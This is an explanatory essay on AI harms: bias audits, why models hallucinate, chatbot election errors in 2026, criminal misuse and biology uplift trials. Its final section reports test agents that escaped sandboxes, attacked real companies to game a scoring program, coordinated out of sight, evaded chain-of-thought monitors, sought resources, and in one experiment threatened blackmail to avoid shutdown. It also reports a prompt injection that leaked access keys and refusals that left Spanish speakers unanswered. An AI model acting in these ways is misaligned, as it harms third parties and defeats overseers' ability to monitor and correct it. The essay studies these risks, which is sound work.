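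The two audits need not contradict each other. The second audit's prompts stated the candidate's gender or race outright, and an experiment showed, by removing those labels, that they were the main cause of the bias. Gao and colleagues indicated race only through a name. They also used one fixed prompt, so they could not have detected an effect of the advertisement's wording. An employer who read that newer models had no bias against women might well still get a biased shortlist after advertising for "dominant" salespeople.

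### Why chatbots make false statements with confidence

False statements also begin with the training data, but errors in the data are only part of the cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model could be expected to produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible falsehood from a language model.)

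Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text can tell a correct spelling from a wrong one and will rarely misspell a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and a date it produces will almost certainly be false. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the model would misjudge such statements in a true-or-false test. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

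These results apply to a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to produce text resembling its examples. They do not make errors inevitable in a finished product. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. The practical aim is a model that declines when it has no good basis for an answer, and developers can work on this in a second stage of training.

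Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing every time will earn it about 10 points and produce about 90 false statements, while admitting ignorance every time will earn it zero. A company that tunes its model to score well on these benchmarks is therefore tuning it to guess, much as a student learns never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. The researchers asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

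They propose changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty. If models lost a point for each wrong answer, the guesser in the example would finish on about −80, and guessing would raise the score on average only when the model had a better than even chance of being right. They think that adding more specialised tests for hallucination would achieve little while the rankings that companies care about still rewarded guessing.

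Developers also tune models partly on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so new benchmarks alone would leave an incentive to bluff. Ratings can also teach a model to flatter its users. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a more pessimistic view alongside that of Kalai and colleagues, based on a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. That proof matters less in practice than it sounds, because it counts any mismatch with the correct answer, presumably including an honest "I don't know". A voter asking about a deadline needs only a correct answer or a warning that the chatbot cannot supply one.

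There is also evidence that models have a basis for such a warning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which larger models estimated reasonably well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were correct. If that holds for ordinary questions, part of the problem is that training does not reward models for using these estimates. Only experiments can show how many false statements better scoring would remove.

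Unlike election deepfakes, these errors don't require anyone to intend a falsehood, but they can add up. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), which tested chatbots before that year's US presidential election, described how hundreds of small mistakes steadily erode the truth and might leave some voters so confused that they give up.

### What chatbots told voters in 2026

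The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a good opportunity to count such mistakes, because voting rules have official answers. In one survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with the chatbot Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most of the people asking wanted information rather than advice on how to vote.

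The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the mistake was serious enough that a voter might miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

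Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A voter who trusted them could have lost the chance to register.

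Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that, according to Anthropic, some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Gardner's summary does not give the size of the October sample, so it is hard to judge how reliable the ranking of the chatbots is. The overall finding is easier to believe because a second test with a different design also found many errors.

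Schaul and Duncan (2026) ran that test for *The Washington Post* in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They asked six chatbots for a list of races and candidates at an address in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides did not name the congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, so roughly 11% of all the guides had the wrong district and 41% the right one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually left the district out.

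The scoring problem that Kalai and colleagues describe also arises in Schaul and Duncan's newspaper test. Counting only wrong answers favors the chatbots that decline to answer most often, while counting only right answers rewards guessing. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers together, as the test's results allow, is more informative than either count alone.

These numbers are certainly bad compared with an official election website, but less clearly so compared with what voters would otherwise do. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters would spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary web search over a chatbot, but chatbots had since become more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026),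 chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be delighted if students using a search engine did that well.

Error rates fell across three tests of chatbots' election answers, but the tests used different questions and grading, so the falling numbers are weak evidence of a trend. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that about half of the answers in the 2024 test were inaccurate. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a September 2026 study in which nearly a third were incomplete or outdated, and the October figure was 13.9%. None of the tests measured how many people missed a vote because of a chatbot, which is the harm that matters.

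### What the remedies achieve

Even with these gaps, bias and false information are the easiest AI risks to address. They happen often enough that researchers can measure them without waiting for a disaster. Engineers can then change a system and repeat the test to see whether the problems became less frequent. There is also time to correct most individual errors, since a company can reconsider an applicant and a chatbot can give the next voter the correct date.

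The hiring studies show how sensitive audits can be. With 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues could detect gaps of less than one percentage point, which no employer would notice by reading applications. But an audit's results apply only to the model, prompt and product tested. The dispute over Claude's safeguards was about this limit, and the effect of wording in job advertisements suggests that employers should test a tool with their own advertisements.

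Changing the model can reduce bias. Among OpenAI's models, the gap between white and Black names went from 2.12 points in favour of white applicants in 2023, to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, to no clear gap in 2026. The 2024 result shows that a correction can create a new bias, so somebody has to measure again after each change. Moving a decision threshold is quicker and cheaper because it needs no retraining. Where the law allows it, an employer could lower the cut-off for women until equal shares of men and women got interviews. But as the COMPAS example shows, a new threshold trades one kind of error for another and cannot remove them all.

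Training a chatbot to decline more often also has a drawback. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of the voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This caution protects Spanish speakers from some false answers, but it also treats them unequally by leaving many of them without an answer.

Citing sources lets users check an answer only if the source is right. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT named the wrong congressional district and cited a website that had made the same mistake. The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the other errors to similar sites. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply verified election information, but these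 did not prevent significant errors. Velez would prefer election tools to draw on a curated, verified database rather than the whole internet. That should help with deadlines and districts, which have official lists, but it would be of little use for questions whose answers nobody has compiled.

Human review, the remedy people turn to most readily, is less effective than it sounds. A recruiter who checks a model's shortlist may bring back the bias that tuning removed, because human recruiters favoured white names by 1.6 points. For chatbots, the reviewer is usually the user. Most of the voter guides included a warning or a link to an official site, often below hundreds of words of confidently worded and partly wrong information. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the *Post* that such disclaimers have limited effect because people do not check. Review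 works better when the reviewer knows the subject, has time to look things up and is accountable for mistakes, as a lawyer is when signing a brief.

Complaints can get companies to fix problems quickly. After the *Post* contacted the companies, Amazon stopped its assistant Alexa from making voter guides, OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responded to such requests, and the owner of the Georgia website corrected the district. These fixes came days before the election, and they came because a national newspaper had checked thousands of addresses. A correction also doesn't help a voter who has already missed the deadline or a defendant who has already served the longer sentence.

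Complaints are much less effective against bias than against false information. A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot can look up the real one, but a rejected applicant can't see how the same application would have fared under a different name. Only someone able to submit both versions thousands of times can find that out.

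## How careless and malicious people cause harm with AI, and what stops them

Bias and invented facts can do harm with nobody at fault. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm or takes too little care, and that person usually succeeds only if four things are true:

- They have a motive, or they are too careless to prevent the harm.
- They can get access to a capable AI system.
- The system gives them uplift, so they can do more with it than with a search engine, a textbook or an accomplice.
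- The target, such as a pensioner or a hospital's computer network, has weak defences.

The harm requires all of these, so removing any one prevents it. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to commit a certain crime, half of them can get a suitable model, a tenth of those can carry out the crime with its help, and one target in five fails to stop them. Then 10 crimes succeed each year (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2). Halving any of the four numbers would halve the total, so a bank that teaches its customers to recognise fraud can prevent as much harm as an AI company that refuses to serve fraudsters.

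In reality the links affect one another, because a determined person can try another company after one turns them away. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the abuse of its model Claude, describes scientists who switched to weaker or more permissive models after Claude's filters blocked them. The filters still limited how much help these scientists got, but probably by less than the multiplication implies.

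A careless person doesn't need uplift to cause harm. In their case the third link is reliance, meaning they let the system do something they should have checked or done themselves.

### How much risk a model adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a new model adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose 100 people try to con strangers by email, another 100 try to break into company networks, and 40 in each group succeed using a new model. If 38 of the email fraudsters would have succeeded with existing tools, the model adds two frauds. If only 10 of the intruders would have succeeded with existing tools, it adds 30 break-ins. Testing the model alone would miss this difference, because it would appear equally capable at both tasks.

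The severity of the harm matters too. A model might quadruple someone's chance of starting an epidemic, from one in a million to four in a million. If the epidemic would kill ten million people, that increase of only three in a million adds an expected 30 deaths for each person who tries.

AI can also increase crime by making it cheaper, even if it doesn't make any criminal more skilful. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, from GAO, the US government's audit office, cites an academic study which reported that AI could cut the cost of phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) by more than 95%. If writing to a thousand people costs $1,000 and the replies bring in $400, the fraud loses $600. If the cost falls by 95%, to $50, the same fraud makes a profit of $350.

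### Careless use and its remedies

Courts have the clearest records of careless AI use. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. In one, a claim for about £90 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

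The same problem occurs in medicine, where it is less likely to be discovered. Opposing lawyers have every reason to check each other's citations, but doctors have no opponent to check the notes or doses they copy from an AI system.

Agents create a second kind of negligence, which is giving an agent more permissions than its task needs. Those permissions limit what the agent can do, including any harm nobody asked for. Anthropic describes an AI vendor whose automated system for testing models held live access keys for several AI providers. A Russian-speaking criminal fed the system malicious instructions that made it reveal the keys, then used them to attack the vendor and others. Keys with a low spending limit and no access to the live service would probably have been enough for testing. The harm required both negligence and malice, and better habits at the vendor would have limited the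 damage whatever the criminal wanted.

Training is the usual first remedy for carelessness. It helps people who don't know that chatbots invent sources, but by 2025 most lawyers probably knew. Professional duties work better on people who know the risk but are in a hurry. In the 2025 judgment, the court referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that worse cases could lead to contempt proceedings. But most people who use AI at work have no regulator, and a company can discipline them only for mistakes it discovers.

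Safe defaults also protect people who skipped the training. An agent might start with permission to read files but not to delete them, and ask before it sends money or changes anything it cannot restore. To guard against AI mistakes, Shah and colleagues similarly recommend introducing systems in stages, checking that an action is safe before the system takes it, and keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations. But each approval request takes time, and a user who gets fifty a day will soon approve them all without reading them.

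### Fraud, faked voices and cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic found that a China-based company was using Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting and believed that everyone on the apps was human. The company also hired real people, mainly for live video calls and other checks that the software could not pass. Claude mainly increased the scale of the deception. Any swindler can keep up a few false romances, but running thousands simultaneously would previously have required a large staff.

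Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic figures on how often they happen are scarce.

Deepfakes imitate real people. Anthropic reports that a user with links to an Iranian domestic security operation used Claude to help run a propaganda project that used cloned voices of three Iranian writers. The project targeted people who trust those voices, and it also harmed the writers, since people may believe they said things they never said.

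Cyberattacks have changed more than fraud has, because agents can now carry out much of the work. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, an agent for programmers, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and got into a few. By spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist was using Claude against European political parties, media and think-tanks, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic says campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier.

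A controlled trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found much less uplift (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The researchers asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants AI tools. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical experience, but the differences were generally too small to rule out chance.

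The trial results and the real cases are probably both accurate. Aguirre and colleagues tested people below expert level, mostly with models from 2025, while Anthropic picked the most notable cases it had found and says they are not typical. By 2026 some attackers were getting a great deal of help from AI, but these cases don't show that an average beginner would.

### What the biology trials measured

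The gap between how well AI models answer questions and what people have shown they can do with them is widest in biology. By early 2025, one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But answering questions about laboratory work differs from doing it, and early trials compared only written plans or answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people and an exercise by the research organisation RAND. Neither found that using a model gave people a significant advantage over using the internet alone.

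*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial so far, which took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous questions) that normally run alongside them. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They received no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

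Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. With so few finishers, the comparison is very imprecise, and AI could have cut the chance of finishing to a quarter or raised it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also reached more of the intermediate steps in the procedures.

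One possible explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from text. The participants' views partly fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the people with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose materials before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of that smaller group,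 so the practical work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

The people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. But bad advice from the models partly caused the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on inexperience as a defence, because they think the simplest routes to harm require only basic skills.

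AI has much larger effects in trials done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions, coding problems and similar tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Making a weapon still requires laboratory work and all the other steps, so being four times as accurate on these tasks does not make a novice four times as likely to succeed.

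A large uplift in the laboratory would raise the overall risk by a smaller factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is partly because novices are only some of the people who could cause one.

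### Amodei's forecast after three years

In 2023, Amodei warned that AI could fill in the missing pieces of a biological attack by July 2026, but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

Amodei's prediction is hard to test because it assumed no guardrails, and the companies did add them. The absence of an attack therefore does not prove him wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and called it a precaution. These decisions show that the companies were worried, but they do not prove that the models could provide such help.

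The laboratory trial is the fairest test of the forecast at the two-year mark, because its models ran without the usual filters. The results count against the forecast, since by the summer of 2025 AI had not filled in all the missing pieces for novices, and some of what it supplied was wrong.

At the three-year mark, the evidence is more favourable to Amodei, but it comes mostly from tests on computers. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent progress was concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites research in which current models accurately guided users through advanced virus work. Amodei was probably about right on when models would have the knowledge, but too early on when an untrained person could use it.

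His forecast that AI would enable a wider range of people to do serious damage came closer to the truth in cybersecurity. In 2023 he gave no evidence for this and said only that he suspected similar misuse might be possible there. By 2026 a lone activist, criminal gangs and state spies were all running large operations with the same commercial model.

### Stopping malicious users

Developers' first defence is to train models to refuse harmful requests. This costs little per conversation and discourages people who are not very determined. In the cyberattack trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times, which slowed them down.

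Refusals vary a great deal between companies. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!': Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* describes a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Even the market leaders are unreliable. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

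A better-trained model would still have trouble with requests that look harmless. No single conversation on the dating apps revealed the fraud, because an honest role-playing service also involves flirting under an invented name. In biology, the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five groups of scientists whose use of Claude worried the company, but does not claim that any of them meant harm. Two were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely with the stated aim of finding medicines. Claude's filter let most of that work through because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

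Anthropic concludes that companies can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. OpenAI already does something similar in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, which offers its specialised life-sciences model to eligible university laboratories that apply. Vetting checks who people are, which is easier than guessing what they intend, but it shuts out honest researchers without a recognised employer. It also fails if the employer itself intends harm. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

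Companies can also watch for abuse across many conversations, which is how Anthropic found the dating apps. This monitoring catches abuse that no single exchange would reveal, though often after the harm has begun. One operator Anthropic banned was back within days. A consultant had used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system was unaffected because it ran on other models inside the country. Monitoring also requires companies to keep records of what people ask, which honest users may reasonably dislike.

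All these measures depend on the model staying on the company's computers. A thief who copied its weights (the trained parameters) could run it without filters or monitoring. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval, and requiring researchers to work through secure interfaces. This security is expensive and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, so companies may do less of it than the public would want.

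A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have done this to Claude on a large scale, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copies. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a motive to stress the danger, but its claim about safeguards is plausible, because training a model to imitate Claude's reasoning would not necessarily teach it to refuse the requests that Claude refuses.

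Later defences work whichever AI model the attacker used. Before a plan becomes physical material, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism and has a good reason to want it. This protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists DNA screening among the gaps in current American safeguards.

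### Finding and repairing software flaws

A cyberattack usually depends on an unrepaired software flaw, and AI helps both attackers and defenders find such flaws. If defenders find and repair them before attackers can use them, AI could make computers safer overall.

By 2026, both attackers and defenders were making serious use of AI to search for software flaws. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organisations, which were using it to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose AI agents kept searching the software of network devices and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month.

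Software flaws can easily be found faster than they are fixed, because somebody who understands the program has to change it and make sure that nothing else breaks. Every user then has to install the new version, and some criminals race to exploit the flaw after the fix exists but before everyone has installed it. Attackers use only a small minority of known flaws, but if that share stays the same, doubling the number of known flaws will double the number that attackers use.

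A large software company can pay people to work through a long list of repairs, but a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings can't, even if large companies depend on the program. Paying for repairs, or using AI to write and test them, may therefore improve security more than finding flaws faster would.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Developers who release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, can no longer vet its users, watch for abuse or take the model back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, because people can copy and change the model without the developer seeing. The original model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the skill can retrain their own copy to remove it.

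Carelessness can have the same effect. Companies often fine-tune an open model, which means training it further for a particular job. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless and commonly used. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own records and did not retest the safeguards might never notice that they had weakened.

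Most of the remaining defences, such as DNA screening and software repair, are outside the model. Developers can also build a defence into the model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which this filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as methods applied after initial training did. Filtering is less useful when the dangerous knowledge is also useful, such as knowledge of security flaws, which most programmers would want a model to have.

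Defenders of open models reply that these models keep a few companies from controlling the technology and let outsiders study how models work and make them safer. The *Singapore Consensus* accepts both benefits. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records stay in the hospital.

They also reply that the marginal risk of releasing a model is small if one of similar ability is already available. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on one set of questions about biological risk. Other open models did about as well, so people would still have had access to models with similar scores if OpenAI had kept gpt-oss-120b private.

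The developer of Beam, another open-weight model, made a similar case in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes a trial in which 20 people had five hours to write a hypothetical plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The report concludes that neither model gives novices significant extra help. Twenty people are too few to show that. None of them worked without AI, so the trial also could not measure what either model adds to an ordinary web search.

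Comparing each model only with the last one released also hides gradual change. If every release made attackers 10% more effective, no single release would look alarming, but after eight releases attackers would be more than twice as effective. The marginal-risk argument is strong for releasing a model that only matches what people can already download, but it doesn't support releasing the first model that clearly exceeds that. Before releasing that first model, the developer needs to know what it could do after a malicious user retrained it. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing this before release.

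## How a very capable AI system could escape control or act on the wrong values

Fraudsters and spies want the harm that AI helps them do. With AGI risks nobody has to want it, because the harm comes from what the system itself is trying to achieve. ("Trying" and "wanting" are shorthand here for the results that a system's actions steer towards, and imply nothing about feelings.)

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten the waiting list for surgery, and the system deletes the names of the most complicated patients. This is a failure of alignment, because the hospital wanted to treat people sooner. If a manager notices and restores the names, the system is still controllable and the harm is a few days' delay. The harm is far worse if nobody can tell that patients are missing, or if the system can undo the manager's correction.

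A controllable system with bad values can be safe, but only if the people controlling it have good intentions, because it would obey a dictator as readily as a hospital. Developers can't yet rely on alignment alone either. Loss of control and wrong values can also make each other worse, since a system with the wrong goal may be more likely to achieve it by avoiding correction.

### The break-ins of 2026

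In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents instead found flaws in an internal server that supplied software, and used the server to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

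METR and the research group Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

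The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack were among those 198. Most agents already had the secret code that counted as an answer, but they had read online that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. Many joined the attack to learn how the program worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the program did not make this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

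Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but it resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few did damage in order to stop the transfer of private data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into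 one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Liu and Gold's CNN report, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, describes a separate test, run by the UK AI Security Institute with lowered safeguards, in which an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

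At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis, who is now also chief scientist at Google's parent company, called the year's incidents "early warning shots". According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said today's systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up.

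### An objective that only approximates the intention

The argument that such behaviour could end in a loss of control starts with how developers train a system. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. A score captures only what developers were able to measure, so "write good software" becomes "pass these tests". Exploiting the difference between the goal and the score is called reward hacking. About a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In 2026 OpenAI found a more sophisticated case, in which an agent told to recreate a piece of software earned a high score by using an unknown flaw in the testing interface to copy the original.

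Training can strengthen cheating even when graders catch most of it. Suppose a pass earns one point, a failure or a detected cheat earns nothing, and an honest attempt at a hard task passes 10% of the time. If graders catch 70% of cheats and pass the rest, cheating earns 0.3 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.1. On an impossible task, an honest attempt earns nothing, so cheating scores higher on average if it has any chance of going undetected. Awarding half a point for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would change this, because cheating would then score higher only if graders missed more than half of it.

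This part of the argument has the best evidence, but it doesn't apply equally to all work. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a system has little room to score well without doing the work, but there is no such check for whether medical advice is good or a business report is honest.

### A different goal that fits the training data

Even a perfect score in training would not determine which goals a system learns, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. An assistant with the goal of helping its users and one with the goal of winning their approval will act alike except when the truth is unwelcome. If the training never includes such cases, it can't favour one goal over the other.

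OpenAI thinks something like this explains the message board. It had trained some agents to work together using an approved tool, and it believes the habit spread to agents that had no such tool. The agents seem to have learned to share their findings, but not that they should do so only when allowed.

Developers can add training examples that separate the two goals, but only if they think of those examples in time. Anthropic's checks before release missed the problem because it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. There is much weaker evidence that training could also give a system a lasting goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task in its incidents.

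### Why almost any goal favours resources and survival

Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal, and an AI system can't finish its work after someone switches it off. It may therefore seek resources or resist a shutdown even if nobody trained it to value resources or staying on.

In one small example, Claude Mythos 5 went from an exercise in finding hidden text to a search for money within a few steps. It needed an account to publish its program, an email address to open the account, and, it thought, a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

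The evidence that AI systems try to avoid being shut down is more mixed. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude threatened to blackmail a user who was planning to turn it off. An article for the technology publisher O'Reilly says that researchers reproduced this in other models, but its author knew of no case outside research. A staged test can show that a model is capable of such a threat, but not how often it would make one in ordinary work. Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents at OpenAI that deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. An agent has a reason to stay switched on only if its goal depends on it, and here other agents could carry on. That isn't very reassuring, since a group that will give up members for its goal may be harder to stop than a single agent.

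This step is much weaker when the goal is modest. An agent that has to book a restaurant table by six o'clock gains almost nothing from taking over a data centre. Developers could stick to short, limited tasks, but customers also want agents that can run a project for weeks.

### Overseers who are less able than the system

People can correct an AI system's bad goal only if they notice it. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable than their supervisors, especially when the systems work much faster than people and in large numbers. A supervisor who can't follow a technical argument can't tell whether it is deceptive, and nobody can read the work of a thousand agents as they produce it.

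Automated monitoring and testing can also fail. Developers use monitors, AI systems that read another model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitors missed the attack because the model's notes led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to what they will do later.

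However, checking work is often easier than doing it, which could undermine this argument. Someone who couldn't write a program can still see that it has opened a connection to a stranger's computer. In July the supervisors were capable enough but weren't watching the right place. OpenAI found that its current monitoring, had it been running then, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

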